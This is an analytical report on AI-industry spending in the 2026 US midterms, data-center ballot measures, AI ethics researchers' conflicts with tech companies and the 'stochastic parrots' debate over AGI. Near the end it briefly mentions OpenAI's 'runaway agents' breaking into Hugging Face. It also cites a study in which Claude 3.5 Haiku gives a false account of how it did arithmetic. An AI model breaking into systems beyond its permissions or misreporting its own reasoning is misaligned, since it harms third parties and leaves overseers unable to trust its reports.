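Published totals range from about $50 million to $250 million because they count different things. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives the highest total, which includes the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake accounts for $166 million of it, according to NDTV Profit. Some other large figures are for money raised. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), but it ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent.

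| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, in primaries only | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | All AI-focused super PACs, from federal records up to 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| At least $117 million | Public First's own figure of $63 million, plus $54 million for Leading the Future | NDTV Profit |
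| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

The $117 million probably includes spending that the federal records leave out. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, and its nonprofit can run issue ads. The $72.3 million may also be missing late payments, since the committees' final reports were not due until 3 December.

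According to Gage's figures, groups that favour stricter AI rules outspent those that favour lighter ones, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, about six times as much as all the AI-focused super PACs combined, mainly on Republicans.

### Bores, Foushee and Graham

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Both networks usually avoided mentioning AI in their ads, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026), but this race was an exception. Although Leading the Future opposed Bores's law, it appealed to voters' concern about AI safety in one attack ad, which brought up his past support from the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried and asked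 whether that was who should be "shaping AI safety for our kids".

Bores lost by about four points to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly. Lasher had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. A super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher. With Leading the Future's money, outside spending against Bores came to about $18 million, slightly more than the nearly $17 million that Public First and a smaller group spent for him. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but nobody can tell whether its ads produced it. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Manhattan Democrats did not reject AI regulation by choosing him.

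The network also lost donors over the victory. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again.

In a March primary in North Carolina, Public First backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, against a progressive, Nida Allam. Foushee won narrowly, and Miller and colleagues put Public First's help at more than $1.6 million. In California, Guardrails Alliance sided with the challenger and attacked a sitting Democrat, Jimmy Gomez. It also spent $300,000 on Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who defeated him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Groups that agree on the need for stricter AI rules can therefore be on opposite sides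 of the Democratic Party's internal fights.

The industry's biggest general-election loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Trump picked Darline Graham for the state's Senate race. In the final weeks, as the seat began to look unsafe, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future began supporting her. Stan puts the two groups' spending on her at $4.8 million. White counts nearly $4.1 million, and Gage found $3.2 million in federal records, perhaps because the records did not yet include the last payments. Graham received 46.5 percent of the vote and lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" and promised more protection for children online.

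Carson concluded from this race that being in favour of data centers "can't help you". Graham's defeat supports a weaker claim, that the industry's money was not enough to save her. Much of that money arrived because she was already in trouble, so her defeat does not show that it harmed her.

### A high win rate and a bad record

NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates and that 41 of them won, with two races not yet called. Gage writes that the network "lost every competitive general-election race it entered". Both can be true because most of the 48 were never in danger of losing. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which a group gives fairly small sums to near-certain winners to gain their goodwill and improve its record.

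Gage's "every" is a little too strong. She lists the defeats of Graham, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, but White records the network's spending on Buckhout as help in her primary. If primary spending counts, so does the more than $300,000 the network spent on Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who won a hard-fought race in November. Gage herself notes his win as an exception. The network's record in close races would then be one win and three losses, which is still poor.

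Moskowitz beat Scott Singer, a Republican whom Public First had supported. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including the Democrats Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, but most of its Republicans lost. In these races, a candidate's party predicted the result better than which side of the AI industry had paid for the ads.

The money spent on safe seats may still have been useful, because the winners will vote on AI bills too. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have about 56, so a few friendly senators could stop a bill. But the network can't count on the candidates it helps. Donalds backed state AI rules after the network spent $2 million on him, and Public First ran ads for him as well.

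### Data centers on the ballot

Many of the 40 successful measures set limits rather than bans, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The most common kind capped a project's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, while others paused construction for periods such as 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for certain industrial projects. Counts vary with the period covered. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, reports that voters chose limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided in the whole year up to early November.

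Across the measures, 77 percent of voters opposed data center development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The places that voted on these measures were not representative of the country. Citizens rather than officials proposed more than half of them, which they would be most likely to do where opposition was already strong. Of the successful measures, 21 were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). But the NBC News exit poll found similar opposition nationally, with 76 percent of midterm voters saying they would oppose a new data center in their own community.

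### How far AI decided the election

When NBC also asked how much the issue had mattered, 23 percent called it "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 percent called it a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Campaigners on several sides have quoted the combined figure of 56 percent. Yet when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters after the election what had driven their choice, AI came last, at 1 percent, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). As in the pre-election polls, many voters who called AI important ranked other issues above it. In exit polls, almost 40 percent named the economy as their top concern and nearly a third named the state of democracy, according to The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026).

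Democrats believed the issue would help them. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a count of more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in which they ran ads against technology companies or data centers. In Texas, the Republican governor Greg Abbott stopped issuing new data center permits after promising to make the state the "epicenter of AI development". He lost to a Democrat who told voters that the pause was in name only.

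Abbott might have lost anyway. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and the cost of living and the war in Iran had angered voters. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the main super PAC for Senate Republicans spent more than $558 million and lost its five most expensive races. AI money was a small part of those contests, so it does not explain why Republicans lost them.

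The national swing also makes the most impressive record of the election less impressive. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance claim that all 11 of the targets they had between them were defeated. Jon Husted, the Ohio senator, was on both lists, so the targets were ten people. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Republicans were losing almost everywhere. Gomez is the only one whose defeat can't be explained by a swing between the parties.

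Better evidence of an effect comes from Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), in which researchers describe their August survey of 1,000 adults. People who opposed data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. The causation could run either way, since people who had already turned against Trump may have turned against data centers because he supports them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

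The same August survey is the best guide to what opponents of data centers fear, because respondents gave their reasons in their own words. The environment came up most often, at 28 percent, followed by noise and other effects on quality of life, at 15 percent. Thirteen percent expressed distrust of AI or its makers, and 10 percent mentioned higher utility bills. Few of these reasons concern human extinction, and a vote for a 25-megawatt cap would do little to prevent it. Some candidates did raise this danger. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia spoke of technology tycoons who build bunkers while warning of extinction. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters were seldom angry about any one thing AI was doing but felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control.

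## Case histories behind AI ethics researchers' distrust of technology companies

AI ethics researchers' distrust of technology companies comes largely from particular events, several of them at Google between 2018 and 2021. It predates the 2026 campaigns, in which many candidates ran against technology companies because voters disliked them. Some of these researchers worked for the companies they now criticise, and they cite what happened there as a reason to doubt the companies' claims about AI in general, including that AGI is near.

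### Gender Shades

In the spring of 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Light-skinned people made up 80 percent of one standard set of test photographs and 86 percent of another, so for *Gender Shades* (2018) they built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations were at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist graded the skin colour of each face on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the three lightest grades "lighter" and the other three "darker".

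The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that each program got wrong. The last two columns give the difference in percentage points between each program's best and worst groups, in the original test and in a repeat in August 2018.

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
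| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 33.8 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 34.4 | 16.7 |

A single accuracy figure hid these differences. IBM's program misclassified 12 percent of the faces in the new set. One older set was 59 percent lighter-skinned men and 4 percent darker-skinned women. If its error rate for each group had stayed the same, the program would have misclassified only 5 percent of the faces in that set. A company that used such a set could have missed the problem, so the results are better evidence of neglect than of concealment.

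Because the African portraits varied more in quality, Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether poor photographs could explain the errors. They looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistently good, and every face that Microsoft's program got wrong there belonged to a darker-skinned woman. They had not tested face recognition, the technology police use to identify suspects, but in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 algorithms and found racial disparities in that too. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

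The researchers had sent the three companies their results in December 2017, before publication. IBM released a new version of its program within about two months, and the other two companies did so within about six. All three programs improved most on darker-skinned women. Amazon's program, which the first test had not covered, still misjudged 31 percent of them in August 2018. In June 2020, after large protests against racism, IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to police until Congress passed a law regulating it.

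The companies corrected the fault after outsiders had measured it and named them. But IBM reported that its new version had an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, while the repeat test found 17 percent. IBM had counted only the faces about which its program was at least 99 percent confident. Microsoft's role reflects better on the industry, because Gebru was working at Microsoft Research when she published a paper criticising a Microsoft product.

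### Project Maven

In March 2018, journalists revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage. Castelino noted in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) that the technology could improve the targeting of drone strikes. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and could not outsource moral responsibility for its technologies (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). About a dozen employees resigned.

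On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told her staff that the company would not renew the 18-month contract when it ended in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. Google soon published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons, but dropped that pledge in February 2025. By May 2026 it had a new Pentagon AI contract. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) judged that the staff who objected had little leverage.

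People could lose trust in Google over Maven without believing that it was hiding research. They disagree about whether a company should help its country's armed forces, and Google could change its mind honestly. But the history suggests that Google's commitment depended on how much pressure its employees could apply, which matters to researchers deciding how much to trust a company's ethical commitments.

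### Gebru's and Mitchell's departures from Google

Gebru later moved to Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led an AI ethics team. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models. Google asked Gebru to withdraw it, and by early December she no longer worked there. According to Fortune (2020), she and the company agree that the dispute began with that request but disagree about much of the rest.

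Gebru gave her account in an email to an internal list for women and their allies, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. The policy staff sent no comments for two months. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper within about a week. A manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she could not learn who had written them. She answered them in detail and, she wrote, received only another order to retract. In the same email, she complained that efforts to hire more women were useless because no leader was held accountable for the results, and she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity.

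Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although the company required two weeks for review. Somebody had approved it and the authors had submitted it before the reviewers responded. The reviewers then decided that it did not meet Google's standard. Dean said that the paper discussed the environmental impact and bias of large models but left out later research on efficiency and recent work on reducing bias. Gebru had replied with conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone the managers had consulted. Dean said that she had offered to leave if Google refused, and that the company had accepted her resignation.

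According to The Next Web, Gebru agrees that she set conditions and said she would otherwise "work on a last date". But she wrote in a post quoted by Information Age, "I hadn't resigned." She had meant to discuss the matter after her holiday. Megan Kacholia, a Google manager, ended her employment immediately. Kacholia wrote that it should end sooner than Gebru had proposed because parts of Gebru's email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", as reported in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*.

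More than 1,200 Google employees signed a letter calling the affair "unprecedented research censorship", according to Gadgets 360. Columbia Journalism Review reported that more than 1,500 academic researchers also protested.

An honest reviewer might have made Dean's criticisms. But reviewers usually ask authors to add missing research, and Gebru says she could not find out whether changes would be enough. Google was also building large language models, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. Because of the secrecy, we can't tell how much that interest mattered. The paper mainly reviewed published work, so withdrawing it would have suppressed an argument by Google's own experts rather than secret measurements. It appeared in 2021 anyway, and the dispute helped make it famous.

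Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside its systems. According to news reports, she was searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had mistreated Gebru. Both accounts could be true, and a company may dismiss someone for moving files. Still, within three months Google had lost both leaders of the team it employed to criticise its technology, and many AI ethics researchers concluded that they could not do such work safely inside a large company.

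### DAIR and the data workers

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) a year after leaving Google. According to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, it began with $3.7 million from five philanthropic organisations, including the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations. Even while working at Google, she had found it easier to influence the company's policy through outside pressure. She had given colleagues similar advice in her last email, citing the Congressional Black Caucus, which she believed had started forcing technology companies to publish staff diversity figures.

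A grant-funded institute has to please its donors, as a corporate laboratory has to please its managers. Gebru answered that she would find other philanthropists if DAIR's research offended one. With several donors, she is less dependent on any one than she was on Google, though a subject that all of them disliked would still be hard to fund.

DAIR studies, among other subjects, the people who prepare data for AI systems. In January 2023, TIME reported that workers in Kenya had taken home about $1.30 to $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI needed the labels to train a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT. It had agreed to pay the workers' employer, the contractor Sama, $12.50 an hour. Sama said this had to cover all its costs, not only wages.

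Gebru and two colleagues had argued the previous year that AI companies depend on such workers while presenting their products as intelligent machines. This is well supported as a complaint about wages and credit, but it proves less about what the machines can do. The Kenyan workers helped to train a filter but did not write ChatGPT's answers, and low pay for the people who helped build the program does not change its abilities.

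### Studies of corporate capture

Most AI ethics researchers have never worked at Google. Several studies argue that technology companies also influence university researchers through *corporate capture*, in which companies' money, data or jobs shape what researchers or regulators study and say.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954 cigarette makers ran a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with public health experts. They then funded a great deal of research, some of it good but most of it unrelated to the effects of smoking. Their lawyers rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and looked for work that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping birds as pets. The funding improved the companies' image, gave them influence over universities and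 scientists' choice of questions, and helped them find experts who might testify for them.

Abdalla and Abdalla found similar activities in the technology industry. When public opinion turned against them, companies paid for conferences and research centres on AI ethics. Leaked documents showed that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" on some subjects. Google had itself dismissed a campaign group's critical research on the grounds that a rival, Oracle, had paid for it.

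The paper's best-known figures concern computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies. Of the 33 professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 and gave enough information, 19 (58 percent) had received such money at some point. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and student funding, the number rose to 32 (97 percent).

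Another 16 ethics professors did not give enough information to be counted. If none of them had received company grants, the share of ethics professors with such grants would fall from 58 percent to 39 percent, and if all of them had, it would rise to 71 percent. The share among professors who worked on AI of any kind was also 58 percent (48 of 83). Companies funded much of the field, so these numbers are not evidence that companies singled out ethics researchers.

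The 97 percent figure doesn't show that industry money changed anyone's conclusions, and it includes any professor who had one internship 20 years ago. Gebru would count too if she had been on one of the four faculties, because she had worked for Microsoft and Google. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies meant to distort research. Courts forced tobacco companies to hand over their internal documents, and nobody has comparable documents from the technology industry. Abdalla and Abdalla chose the tobacco comparison partly because it provokes disgust, since earlier readers had refused to see any conflict of interest. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

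In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, argued that the AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from the data and computing power of a few large companies, not from scientific breakthroughs. Researchers who study modern AI therefore need those companies' resources, which lets the companies shape what the public knows. She compared this to the Cold War, when the American military paid for much of the country's science and punished scientists who dissented. On her account, requiring professors to disclose their grants would not help much, because even a professor without company money would need access to a company's systems.

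Her account of dependence can be true even if she underrates the science. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a new technique when Google researchers published it in 2017. Her account also doesn't imply that progress will stop soon. If the advances came from data and computing power, they might continue for as long as companies can afford more of both. Other writers have extended the argument to neighbouring fields, and *Capital and CHI* (2025) applies it to research on how people interact with computers.

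In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022), Young, Katell and Krafft examined the main academic conference on AI ethics. Its sponsors in 2021 included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, and at least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology companies. Their main example was a paper the conference accepted in 2021 about Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants.

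Pymetrics had paid for the audit and set its scope. Four of the eight authors were its employees, including the chief executive. The audit tested whether the software satisfied an American guideline on discrimination. Under the guideline, each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. If half of the men pass, for example, at least 40 percent of the women should. The software met the standard, and the company advertised the software as "independently audited".

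Young and colleagues objected that the authors would probably not have submitted an unfavorable result, and that the company had chosen a narrow meaning of fairness. They did not find that the result was wrong. The published paper disclosed the arrangement, although the reviewers had read an anonymous version and may not have known about it. The arrangement let the university researchers see source code that Pymetrics would not have shown to an outsider. Buolamwini and Gebru could stay independent because anyone could buy access to the programs they tested, but researchers who need to see inside a company's system often have to accept the company's terms.

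For *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 60 people who had written, reviewed or organised for the FAccT conference. Worry about industry's influence was a major theme of the answers, and one respondent said that some questions "are difficult to ask within industrial research". Young and colleagues wanted a public register of research funding, many more activists at the conference, and sessions designed to bring out disagreement. Their case that industry has captured the conference has an obvious limit, since the same conference published *Gender Shades*, "Stochastic Parrots" and their own paper.

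### From distrust to doubt about AGI

Some critics argue from this history that if companies suppressed evidence of the harm they do now, nobody should believe what they say about the machines they will build next. Whittaker connected the two subjects in an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She described AI as statistical systems that companies train on surveillance data and then claim are intelligent.

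The first half of the argument applies to fewer of the cases above than it seems to. Only Gebru's dispute and the "positive tone" instructions concern the suppression of research, and Google disputes Gebru's account. *Gender Shades* better supports doubt about technical claims, because it showed that companies were selling programs that worked much worse for some people than a buyer would have guessed. IBM's 3.5 percent supports that doubt even more directly, since the company made its product look better by choosing which results to count.

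A company's bad record makes its claims less informative, but it does not make the opposite of those claims more likely. Suppose someone thinks a company has a 20 percent chance of building a certain system within five years, and the company then announces that it will. If the company was equally likely to say so whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 20 percent. If it is twice as likely to say so when it is true, the estimate should rise to 33 percent. The estimate should fall below 20 percent only if the company is more likely to make the announcement when it is false. Distrust can therefore justify ignoring what executives say about AGI, but anyone who thinks AGI is far off needs other reasons.

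Outsiders can also check many technical claims without trusting anyone. They found the faults in face-analysis programs in 2017 and confirmed most of the improvement in 2018. Microsoft's program worked well on darker-skinned women within 15 months of the first test, so the earlier failures did not show that such programs could never do so. Distrust matters more where outsiders cannot check, as with unreleased models, internal tests and forecasts. Even the report on OpenAI's runaway agents in August 2026 came from researchers OpenAI had brought in, an arrangement that Young and colleagues would want to examine.

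AI safety researchers have also left laboratories in protest, but they generally drew the opposite conclusion from AI ethics researchers about what AI will be able to do. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had come second to new products. Daniel Kokotajlo left the same year because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly when AGI arrived, which he expected soon. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After public criticism, OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would not take back shares from former employees, including those who had refused to sign. Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 followed the same pattern.

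These people distrusted their employers as much as Gebru distrusted hers, so distrust alone cannot explain why she doubts that AGI is near. Kokotajlo had been willing to give up his shares in OpenAI, so he is unlikely to have made his forecast to raise their value. Their agreement is still weaker evidence than it looks. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which also needs people to believe in powerful AI. Researchers who doubt that AGI is possible seldom take jobs making it safe, so most of those who resigned probably expected powerful AI before they were hired, just as Gebru was studying the faults of existing systems before she joined Google.

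## Theory and test results on understanding and AGI

AI ethics researchers also have technical reasons to doubt that AGI is near, which would matter even if every company were honest. Emily Bender and others argue that a language model cannot understand language, however well it performs. Gebru and others argue that "AGI" is too vague to test, which would also make it hard to forecast. Both arguments predate the strongest test results, which are from 2026.

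### Form, meaning and the octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) set out the argument about understanding when the best-known language models were Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. They define *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and *meaning* as the relation between form and something outside language. They write meaning as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, or what a speaker wants to get across. They define *understanding* as recovering i from e. For example, a listener understands "Open the window!" by working out what the speaker wants done and to which window.

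Their argument has four steps:

1. Meaning connects expressions with intents, and intents concern things outside language.
2. A language model is a system trained only to predict strings of text, so its training data contain expressions but no intents.
3. Nobody can learn how two kinds of thing are related from examples of only one kind.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it trains on.

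They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to write that at similar moments. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is and cannot help. Until then, A had supplied the meaning of the replies, assuming that a person had sent them.

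Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, and none of its answers was useful. One was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also cited a study in which BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Its score fell to chance when the researchers added negated versions of the questions, which removed the word cues it had relied on. As further evidence, they noted that Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it.

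This evidence is compatible with a weaker conclusion, that the models of 2019 were too small or badly trained. The argument itself depends on step 3. Critics dispute that step because people write text in response to the world, so its patterns carry information about how ropes, coconuts and catapults behave. Bender and Koller accept that a model picks up "some reflection of meaning" from these patterns. But they say the octopus still could not pick out a coconut if someone showed it several objects. They also say more text would not help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That last point applies only to a learner that memorises, since one that generalises can answer questions it has never met.

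One of Bender and Koller's predictions failed almost at once. They had asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", and none of its five attempts gave eight. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM". OpenAI's GPT-3 was much larger but was also trained to predict text. In May 2020, two months before Bender and Koller presented their paper, Brown and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 had added two-digit numbers without a mistake in their tests. This means either that GPT-3 had learned something of what numbers mean from text alone, or that a system can add without knowing what numbers mean.

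### What "Stochastic Parrots" added

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which Google had asked Gebru to withdraw, repeated the argument about form and explained why readers are fooled. People who talk to each other share common ground and keep track of what the other person believes. When they read a stranger's words, they similarly build a partial picture of the author. They cannot easily stop doing this when there is no author, so they find intent in text that has none.

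In its best-known passage, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language it has seen, according to how likely they are to go together and without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper adds that a model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, "any model of the world", or any model of what the reader is thinking. It warns that a model trained on the web repeats the web's prejudices, and that readers may take the result for somebody's considered opinion although nobody answers for it. It suggests that one way to tell whether a system is really communicating is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, answers for the truth of what it produces.

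They also thought researchers were wasting effort. They argued that if a model can pass a test of understanding by manipulating form, higher scores on such tests may not bring researchers any closer to a machine that understands.

People now use the phrase for several different claims. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, gave it a narrow meaning in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026). She said it named the error of concluding that models are intelligent because they produce fluent language, which people associate with intelligence. She is right that this inference is bad, but its conclusion could still be true. A forum post, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, calls the critique refuted on some interpretations and valid on others, and attributes the confusion to the lack of a clear definition.

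### Images, tools and feedback

As Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer, today's chatbots are not language models in Bender and Koller's sense, because predicting text is only part of how developers train them. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) adds that Bender and her co-authors coined the term "stochastic parrot" for systems very unlike the current ones. Besides rewarding answers that people prefer, developers now train models on pictures paired with text and on the results of running programs the models write.

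Bender and Koller wrote in their 2020 paper that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its training data connect form to something outside it, as far as the data reveal people's intents. In one of their examples, a model trained only on Java programs could not learn to execute one, because its data would not show what the programs did. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped to recognise these tests would have "partial grounding". A coding agent that runs its programs and receives the results has more grounding than that. By the paper's standards, such an agent could learn some of what Java means, and a system trained on labelled photographs could learn to pick out a coconut.

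Bender has not drawn this conclusion. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (February 2026), she still said that language models only manipulate form. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio defended her position in October in a line-by-line reading of the parrot passage. He wrote that a chatbot with access to a live railway timetable may correctly report that a train has left, but that it learns this from more text, so little has changed at the level of meaning.

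A clerk in a windowless office also learns from a screen that the train has left, and nobody doubts that the clerk knows what that means. Salvaggio could answer that the clerk has seen trains. The question is then how much contact with the world a system needs, and what kind. A principle about text alone cannot settle that for systems trained on images and actions. Salvaggio also had trouble with the claim that a chatbot's text reflects no model of the reader, since a whole industry adjusts the text for an imagined reader. He wrote in Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks* that he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for systems of agents, which he prefers to call stochastic flocks.

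### Evidence from inside the models

The claim that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world" is easier to investigate than the claim about intent, because researchers can examine a model's internal activity. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They never showed it a board, but they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered position.

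*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports something similar in the company's commercial chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found activity that represented Texas before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was combining two facts and not just repeating a familiar phrase. When it wrote rhyming verse, it often chose the rhyming word before it began the line.

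The same researchers found evidence that supports Bender's warning about fluent text. The model added two numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done this, it gave the plausible but false explanation that it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school. However, Anthropic was examining its own product, and the researchers' method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

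Before these results appeared, Bender and Koller had argued that internal representations capture some similarities between words but are neither meanings nor intents, and would not help the octopus build a catapult. By their definition of meaning, the Othello and Dallas results do not show understanding. But they make it hard to maintain that a model produces its output without using any representation of the things it describes.

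### Why test scores do not settle the matter

Bender and Koller admitted that if systems trained only on text learned to translate as accurately as systems trained on translated examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they said the right inference might be that accurate translation does not require understanding. The same argument can be made about mathematics, programming or medical diagnosis. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue more generally that even flawless performance of a task people associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent.

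It is coherent to hold that no test score can be evidence of understanding, since a pocket calculator never gets a sum wrong and hardly anyone thinks it understands arithmetic. But if that is so, nobody can predict a system's scores from its lack of understanding. A translator therefore cannot use the argument to find out whether software will take her job, nor can a hospital use it to find out whether an AI agent could break into its network.

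In 2020 Bender and Koller made a testable claim, that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". But unless the test is described in advance, a pass can always mean that the test was not sensitive enough. Bender has also made practical predictions. She wrote the 2025 book *The AI Con* with Alex Hanna, a sociologist who left Google after Gebru's departure and now directs research at DAIR. In it they say that AI "is not going to replace your job" but will make it worse, as quoted in Transformer. They may be right, but the difference between form and meaning doesn't show it, because the prediction depends on how well the software works and what employers do with it.

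A system can also be dangerous without understanding what it does. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they understood what they were doing, just as a chess program can win without knowing that it is playing a game. Bender's practical advice also does not depend on the philosophical claim. She advises that people should not trust text just because it sounds human, and that companies should answer for what their products generate, even if the products turn out to be extremely capable.

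### Testing a system with no stated purpose

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made an engineering argument against AGI in a 2024 paper, whose abstract the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted. Their argument would apply even to a system that understood everything. An engineer who tests a lift knows how many people it should carry and under what conditions. AGI has no such specification, since its promoters want a system that can do anything anywhere. Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can properly test it for safety. They advise researchers to build systems with a clear, limited purpose, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

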